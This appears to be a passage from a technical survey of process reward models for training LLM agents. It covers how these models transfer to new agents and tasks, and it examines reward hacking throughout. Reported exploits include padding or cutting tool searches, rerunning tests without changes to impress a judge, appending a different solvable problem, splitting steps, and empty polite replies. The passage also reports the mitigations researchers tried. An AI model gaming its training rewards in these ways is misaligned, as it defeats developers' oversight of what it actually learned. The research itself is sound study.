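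Most tests don't check whether a reward model can judge an unfinished attempt when a different agent will continue it. Xia and colleagues used a reward model trained only on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent to choose among five other agents' finished attempts, whose results no longer depend on which agent would continue. Average scores improved for all five agents, by 2.9 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 12.6 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger gain doesn't show that the reward model judged the stronger agent more accurately, because that agent may have had more good attempts to choose from.

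The averages also hide a large failure. On ToolQuery, a set of tool-based lookup tasks, the reward model lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent's score from 80.0 to 48.3 but raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama agent's from 81.9 to 84.6. Xia and colleagues don't explain the difference, but since the tools and reward model were the same, something about the Qwen agent's attempts must have caused the reward model to score them wrongly.

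Web-Shepherd chose among five actions at every turn, so it had to evaluate unfinished attempts. It raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on 165 WebArena tasks from 23.6% to 34.5%, and GPT-4o's from 31.5% to 39.4%. WebArbiter raised them to 40.5% and 47.0%. These two PRMs were trained to identify the right action rather than to predict how often a particular agent succeeds, so the second part of the error doesn't apply to them in the same way. The two agents are also closely related, which makes this an easy test of generalisation.

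*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested new agents and new environments with the same method. Its model, Precog-RM, predicts whether an attempt will succeed by comparing it with a few attempts at the same task whose results are known. It is not a PRM and does not score single turns. The main tests used complete attempts by three agents, with four successes and four failures as examples for each task.

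| Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The agent's attempts were in the training data | about 0.86 |
| New agent, trained on two others | 0.835 |
| New agent, trained on one other | 0.795 |

On new benchmarks, the trained model did no better than an untrained one, no matter how much data it was trained on. This is the clearest evidence that a new environment is harder to generalise to than a new agent. But the model is given labelled examples that a normal PRM doesn't get, and these may help it adapt to a new agent.

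Gill and colleagues also used the predictions in GRPO training on customer-service tasks. When the model predicted the result of an unfinished attempt with high confidence, the controller stopped the attempt and used the predicted result as the reward. In one version, the initial examples came from an 80-billion-parameter agent and the agent being trained had 8 billion parameters. That version cut training compute by 47.3%, and the trained agent succeeded on 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary GRPO and 20.8% before training. A version that used only the trained agent's own attempts as examples cut compute by 43.0%, and its agent succeeded on 30.8% of tasks. Starting with another agent's attempts therefore did no obvious harm, although results varied by about 3 points between runs.

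None of these experiments used a PRM trained on one agent's chances of success to score another agent's unfinished attempts, and then ran the second agent from those points to check the scores. Doing so would measure both parts of the error.

### Longer tasks

The studies on tools and websites include tasks of different lengths, but their main results don't show how accuracy changes with length. In Web-Shepherd's training data, the median length was about 5 steps for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones, so comparing these groups wouldn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

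A search that follows a PRM at every turn will make more mistakes in a longer task, even if the PRM's accuracy per turn stays the same. If the PRM picks the right action 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting every choice right over $T$ turns is $0.95^T$, which is 77% for 5 turns, 36% for 20 and 4% for 64. A wrong choice doesn't always make the task fail, since an agent can often recover.

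Accuracy per turn may also fall in longer tasks. The ToolPRMs' supervised training limited each input to 4,096 tokens, and reinforcement learning limited the prompt to 2,048, so these models never learned to use a fact from 50,000 tokens earlier, such as an order number the customer gave at the start. A PRM that predicts success also has to look further ahead in a longer task, and more unexpected things can happen along the way.

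A cleaner test would change the length of the task but keep the agent, the tools and the difficulty of each part the same. For example, customers could ask for one refund or for ten similar ones in the same shop. If the PRM flagged a wrong order number in the first refund but not in the tenth, length would be the likely cause.

### Are general models better judges?

A developer could avoid narrow training by asking a strong general model to judge each turn. The evidence on transfer mostly supports this. GPT-5 scored between 62% and 72% in all four web environments, and the large models did better than every ToolPRM on both sets of unfamiliar tools. Fan and colleagues also found proprietary models consistently better than open ones at labelling agents' steps. These large models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

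WebArbiter's average was 9.1 points higher than GPT-5's, but much of that lead came from Mind2Web, the source of WebArbiter's training data. In the other three environments, WebArbiter averaged 69.6% and GPT-5 averaged 66.5%. WebArbiter has only 7 billion parameters, so this result suggests that a small PRM can match a large judge on new websites if it is trained well enough.

Weak general-purpose models are poor substitutes for trained reward models. In Xia and colleagues' nine environments, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose among five attempts gave an average score of 52.1, compared with 52.7 for a single attempt. When GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-4o's actions in Kim and colleagues' web search, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 31.5% to 26.7%. Zhang and colleagues used the same pair of models and found a small improvement, from 31.9% to 33.0%, so the harm may depend on the prompt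 or on chance. Instructions can matter a lot. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and judge, the success rate was 15.8% without a checklist and 24.2% with one.

The BFCL results suggest that strong judges, despite their broad knowledge, can miss a tool's special rules even when its description is in the prompt. A judge in a new shop might need examples of how the tools behave, so the developer would be back to collecting data for a single environment.

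The other drawback is cost. Kim and colleagues estimated that, at 2025 prices, a tree search with GPT-4o over WebArena's 812 tasks would cost about $14,000, or $17 per task. The average test case in their benchmark had about 81,000 input tokens. Web-Shepherd's 3-billion-parameter version cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o.

In *OpenWebRL* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged whether a web agent had completed its task in each of 12,500 attempts, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate those judgements. The judgements covered whole attempts, but the same approach could make turn-level judging cheaper. The small judge would learn from one set of websites and agents, so a developer would need to test it again before using it on others.

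## How do agents exploit intermediate rewards, and what limits it?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Learned turn-level rewards are prone to it, and the form it takes usually depends on the formula that converts scores into credit. Agents pad their attempts when the formula adds up scores, and may cut useful turns when it compares scores across attempts of different lengths. Most remedies delay an exploit or block one version of it. The more dependable ones either keep a checked final result in the reward or exclude the learned scores from the reward.

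### Why turn scores are easy to exploit

With eight attempts of 20 turns each, training asks a turn-level scorer for 160 scores per task, compared with eight for a model that scores whole attempts. Suppose the scorer badly overrates one turn in 1,000. The chance that a task produces at least one overrated turn is

$$1-0.999^{160}\approx 0.15$$

With eight scores and the same error rate, it would be 0.008. Training then makes the agent produce the overrated turns more often, so the error rate rises.

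Training also moves the agent away from the attempts that the PRM learned from. The agent repeats new behaviours that the PRM overrates, whereas underrating a behaviour does little further harm because training discourages it. Overrating becomes a bigger problem as the agent changes, unlike bias from poor calibration, which is present from the start.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds, as DeepSeek did, that PRMs are more clearly useful for choosing among solutions than for reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

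### Rising scores and falling success

The most direct evidence from an agent comes from Choudhury, who trained one in ALFWorld using a PRM learned from 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall from 82% and eventually reached 70%, even though the process reward on validation data kept rising.

Choudhury names two causes of such hacking: the agent drifts too far from the PRM's training data, or the PRM has too few rollouts to learn from. The experiment was meant to test the second cause by comparing 10,000 rollouts with 70,000. But the paper plots the divergence only for the smaller number, so it doesn't show how much the extra data helped.

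Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose too. One can split the score of PRM $j$ into the true value, an error that all the PRMs share and an error of its own:

$$M_j=Q+b+\varepsilon_j$$

The disagreement between the PRMs depends only on $\varepsilon_j$, because the shared error $b$ raises every score equally. The PRMs had all learned from the same kind of attempts and probably shared blind spots. Choudhury leaves open how to detect the problem without measuring the success rate, which is hard to do at scale.

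### Too few tool calls, or too many

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter PRM to score an agent's searches. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 10,000 attempts, giving each search a 1 if it was both necessary and well made, and a 0 otherwise. When Ma and colleagues used the PRM's scores in GRPO, the agent learned to search less.

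The PRM gave later searches lower scores because they often built on earlier mistakes. Those scores may have been accurate, but the usual version of GRPO for process rewards compares each score with all the scores in the group. Later searches therefore tend to get negative credit, and longer attempts get more of it. For example, if three attempts make one, two and three searches, and every first search scores 0.9, every second 0.7 and every third 0.5, the group mean is about 0.77, so every second and third search gets negative credit.

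| Searches in the attempt | Sum of normalised scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.89 |
| 2 | +0.45 |
| 3 | −1.34 |

No attempt searched better than another at any point, yet the one that stopped first earns the most. Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing first searches only with first searches, second with second, and so on, which would give every search in this example 0. The agent then made 2.72 searches per question instead of 2.36, and accuracy was 42.5% instead of 41.2%. (The paper labels the search counts as PPO results, but PPO doesn't normalise within groups, so they presumably come from GRPO.)

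This was a mild case of hacking. The fix is limited on long tasks because few attempts may reach a tenth search, which leaves little to compare that search with.

Another experiment in the study led to too many searches. With PPO, Ma and colleagues tried rewarding only the quality of a search, without asking whether it was necessary:

| Process reward | Searches per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
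| Quality only | 3.96 | 31.1% |
| Necessity only | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Both | 2.75 | 34.9% |

PPO with final rewards alone reached 32.8%. Under the quality-only reward, every well-written search adds to the total reward, even if it isn't needed. The agent made almost exactly four searches on each of the seven sets of questions, which suggests it had stopped adjusting to what each question required.

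The weight on the process reward matters for the same reason. At a weight of 0.05, four perfect searches earn 0.2, much less than the 1 for a right answer, and accuracy was 34.9%. At a weight of 0.3, they earn 1.2, so an agent can earn more by searching well and answering wrongly than by answering correctly without searching. Accuracy fell to 30.6%, lower than with final rewards alone.

With a suitable weight, the process reward improved more than the agents' ratings from one scorer. Ma and colleagues took agents trained only to search and had them solve mathematics problems with Python code, a tool they had never used. The process reward raised their average accuracy from 33.1% to 36.0% with PPO and from 35.2% to 39.8% with GRPO. Scoring the searches added 8.8% to the time for each training step.

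### Repeating a test to impress a judge

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained agents for programming and command-line work. In this method, the agent first writes a plan for the task. Another language model divides the plan into stages and translates each stage's goals into conditions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Code checks some of the conditions, but a language model has to judge the rest. A stage gets a score $m$ of 1 if it meets its conditions and −1 if it doesn't. With $R$ as 1 for success and −1 for failure, every turn in the stage earns

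$$r=R+0.5\,m\ \text{ after success},\qquad r=R+0.2\,m\ \text{ after failure}$$

One condition might require the agent to repeatedly try to fix a fault and test the result. An agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything. If that raises $m$ from −1 to 1, every turn in the stage receives 1.5 instead of 0.5 in a successful attempt, and −0.8 instead of −1.2 in a failed one.

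Wang and colleagues normally block this trick with a simple check on each turn. When they removed the check and trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps, it repeated commands 66.8% more than the untrained model did. It also printed fixed messages and reread files for no purpose, which filled up its context. It solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 56.0% with the check in place.

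The untrained model solved 44.0%, so the agent was improving at the task while exploiting its judge. A rising success rate therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, which here eliminated more than half of the possible gain.

### Exploits in mathematics

The most detailed catalogue of exploits comes from mathematics, where each step is a line of reasoning and the model gets no feedback from an environment. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on Lightman's human labels and used it to train models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the time, this PRM scored higher than the other PRMs on a standard test of finding the first error in a solution.

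With the usual sum of scores, training still collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average accuracy of the larger mathematics model was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. One of its solutions shows why. In the first three steps, the model thinks about how to approach the problem, and in the other six it tries to solve it. The credit for a step is the sum of its own score and all later ones, before any comparison with other solutions. (The scores here are worked out from the credits that the paper gives.)

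| Step | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Thinking | 0.97 | +2.54 |
| 2. Thinking | 0.75 | +1.57 |
| 3. Thinking | 0.99 | +0.82 |
| 4. Correct | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5. Wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6. Correct | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7. Wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8. Wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9. Wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The PRM's scores are reasonable, but summing them encourages the thinking and discourages the attempt to solve the problem, including its two correct steps, so the model learned to think without ever solving anything.

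Another version of the reward led the model to write its whole solution as one step. This version subtracted a baseline $b$, the average step score of the other solutions, from the score of each step. A solution with $n$ steps and a total score of $S$ then earns $S-nb$. If $S$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.1, a solution written as one step earns 0.4, while the same solution split into five steps earns 0. Cheng and colleagues removed this bias by setting the baseline at the token level and dividing by the maximum response length instead of the number of steps.

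In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found three more exploits when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a PRM that judges each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The simplest reward was the verdict $y$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model learned to fail at the given problem and then append a different one that it could solve. The PRM approved the appended solution, so the reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. With a judge that gave only a verdict, without assessing each step, training did not collapse until about training step 400.

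Another reward gave partial credit for the share of correct steps. If the PRM approves $k$ of $n$ steps, the reward is

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

The model responded by splitting simple sums into many small steps. In one case, a 19-step solution grew to 39 steps during training. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the extra steps raise the first term from 0.358 to 0.379. This small increase matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when all the verdicts in a group agree, such differences determine the whole update.

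The third reward led the model to put each solution in a single step. This reward gave each of a solution's $K$ steps $1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if wrong, then normalised these values across all the steps in the group. Suppose a group has two solutions, one with a single correct step and the other with five correct steps. Each solution's rewards total 1 before normalisation. Afterwards, the single step gets +2.24 and the five steps get −0.45 each, for a total of −2.24. As in the search experiment, pooling steps from attempts of different lengths favours the shorter attempt.

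### Staying close and retraining the scorer

Choudhury's training loop limits hacking by penalising moves away from the previous agent and by retraining the PRM in each round. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy under it is

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{i-1}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

A response that the PRM overrates by $e$ therefore has its odds multiplied by $\exp(e/\beta)$ in each round. The penalty slows this growth, but only a better PRM can stop it. For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and the PRM overrates an exploit by 0.2, with no other difference in value, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of 7.4 per round. Its probability rises from 1% to 7%, 36% and then 80%.

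Retraining the PRM can limit exploitation. Once 7% of responses use the exploit, the new rollouts contain many examples of it and of how those attempts end. In Choudhury's experiments, success levelled off within each round and rose again after the PRM was updated, though the third round added little. This pattern is consistent with retraining undoing some of the exploitation, but each new PRM also learned from a better agent's attempts.

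The method needs new rollouts in every round. It also needs a real success rate to label those rollouts and to choose the best agent at the end. If nobody can check an agent's results, retraining on the judgement of the same kind of model could repeat the mistake.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

When a PRM picks the best of several mathematical solutions, the usual rule is to judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with

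$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big]$$

Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. Every step up to $w$ gets that score as its credit, since it led to the worst step. Later steps can't change the minimum, so they get nothing:

$$G_t=r_w\ \text{ if } t\le w,\qquad G_t=0\ \text{ if } t>w$$

Ordinary training software can do this if it first replaces each score with

$$r_i^*=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i$$

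The fraction gives more weight to lower scores. As $T$ approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and the others drop to 0. The new scores from step $t$ onwards then sum to $r_w$ if the worst step is at step $t$ or later, and to 0 if it has passed, as required. The experiments used $T=0.1$.

In the nine-step example, an exact minimum would give the first seven steps −0.70 each and the last two 0. Thinking no longer earns a reward when the solution is bad, and another harmless step can't raise the total. (Progress scores remove the reward for padding in a different way, because the intermediate values cancel.)

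With the minimum, the same model that had collapsed at step 25 trained stably for over 200 steps and matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps. Its best saved version averaged 48.3% over five tests, the same as with checked answers. The paper gives 49.3%, but its five results average 48.3%. Choosing the best version requires checked answers, so this figure doesn't show what accuracy a developer without them would get.

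At step 270, training broke down anyway. The model started replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it gives a polite opening a high score even when no solution follows. With the minimum, every further step adds another chance of a low score. If each genuine step has a 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution avoids one only 35% of the time. Cheng and colleagues saw this breakdown in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

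Agents could exploit the minimum just as easily. A clean refund in three turns has values of 0.50, 0.60 and 1, so its minimum is 0.50. An agent that finds the customer's account and then stops also gets 0.50. The minimum also gives no credit to a turn that corrects a wrong order number, because that turn comes after the worst one.

Adding a few checked answers helped more than any change to the formula. Cheng and colleagues provided correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems and used the PRM's scores on all 8,000. Training remained stable, and the larger mathematics model's average accuracy rose from 48.3% to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from nine more correct answers on a single 40-problem test, but the two other models also improved, by 2 and 3 points.

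Training still collapsed, at step 365, when the team doubled the weight of the process rewards. The model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so they passed the answer check, and the PRM had not learned to penalise repetition. The collapse was complete five updates after the first warning signs.

### Paying process rewards only for success

Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, gives a process reward only when the final result is correct. In its simplest form, with $R$ as 1 or 0, $m$ as the process score and $w$ as its weight, the reward is

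$$r=R+w\,R\,m$$

One way to limit gaming is to give every failed attempt a reward of 0, however good its steps look. An agent then no longer earns anything for four perfect searches followed by a wrong answer, or for a polite message in place of a solution. The rule adds no overhead, but it needs a reliable check of the final result.

It also gives up much of the benefit of intermediate rewards, because the agent again learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. There is also a risk when all eight attempts succeed, because only the process score separates them and GRPO magnifies the differences. An agent that has mastered a task could then learn to pad its successful attempts, unless padding cannot raise the score.

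Wang and colleagues use a softer version, with the stage score weighted 0.5 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The worst success earns 0.5 and the best failure earns −0.8, so every success earns more than any failure. They use stage scores only in groups where no attempt succeeded or at least 75% did, because final rewards are least informative there.

When every attempt in a group fails, normalisation cancels the small weight on the judge's score, and that score alone determines the update. The method therefore also needs its check for repeated commands.

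### Checks that can only punish

That check is a set of rules that a program can apply without a language model. It penalises a turn if the agent:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- runs only commands that do nothing or wait
- prints a fixed message, from the command line or from a script
- takes no action before the final turn
- repeats a command in the same stage without having changed anything.

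A turn that breaks a rule earns at most −1, even in a successful attempt. Turns that break no rule get no bonus, because a bonus for each one would reward the agent for taking more turns. With this reward scheme, Wang and colleagues saw almost none of the listed behaviours by the end of training.

The rules are easy to apply, but they cover only tricks that someone has already noticed. An agent could get around them by changing a comment between two test runs or alternating between two useless commands. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive solutions a reward of 0, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. Rules can also penalise good behaviour, such as waiting for a long program to finish.

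Agents can also exploit the judge that scores the stages. Wang and colleagues estimate that the judge gave the wrong score to 4.8% of 5,912 stages sampled from the training data. The most common cause was that a stage was too long for the judge to read in full. An agent could learn to produce more such stages during training, which would raise the error rate above this low average.

Rahman and colleagues address appended solutions in a similar way, by giving a solution no reward unless it has exactly one marked answer and no text after that answer. With this rule, training with their best PRM raised the model's average accuracy on six tests from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on an answer key. This run used only the PRM's final verdict as the reward, so the model had no direct incentive to split or merge steps.

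### Using scores only to allocate rollouts

A developer can also keep process scores out of the reward and use them to decide where the agent should try again. RSPO does this with a second copy of the agent. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PATR, which does it within a single group of attempts. PATR starts four attempts at a programming task and pauses them every 13 turns for scoring. It continues each of the best two in two different ways, lets most of the others continue unchanged, and stops any that score far below the median or repeat the same action six times. GRPO then trains the agent on the final results alone.

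These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a 4-billion-parameter agent solved:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 22.2% |
| Branching at random | 24.8% |
| Branching by a judge's scores | 26.0% |
| Branching by a PRM's scores | 27.2% |

Random branching alone accounted for 2.6 of the 5 points. The PRM added the other 2.4, or 12 tasks out of 500, which is a modest gain for a single run. The settings matter at least as much, since creating three continuations of only the best attempt gave 22.0%, no better than ordinary GRPO.

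PATR limits hacking by using the PRM's scores to decide which attempts get a second continuation, rather than as rewards. Li and colleagues warn that their PRM may favour long responses. If its scores were rewards, that bias would directly teach the agent to be wordy. In PATR, the bias gives a wordy attempt a second continuation, so its early turns count twice, but their credit still depends on whether the continuations solve the task. The PRM also scores the agent less often, at most three times in an attempt of 50 turns.

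The scorer still has some influence on training. Attempts that continue from the same point share any mistakes made before it, so the group no longer represents what the agent would do by itself. Attempts that PATR stops also stay in the training data as failures, including any that would have succeeded. Keeping them raised the result from 25.8% to 27.2% with the PRM, and from 23.4% to 26.0% with the judge. But it also lets an agent gain by writing whatever keeps the scorer from stopping it. The threshold makes this rare, since PATR stops an attempt only if it scores more than 0.5 below the median on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold that stopped more attempts would save more computation but give the agent more reason to game the scorer.
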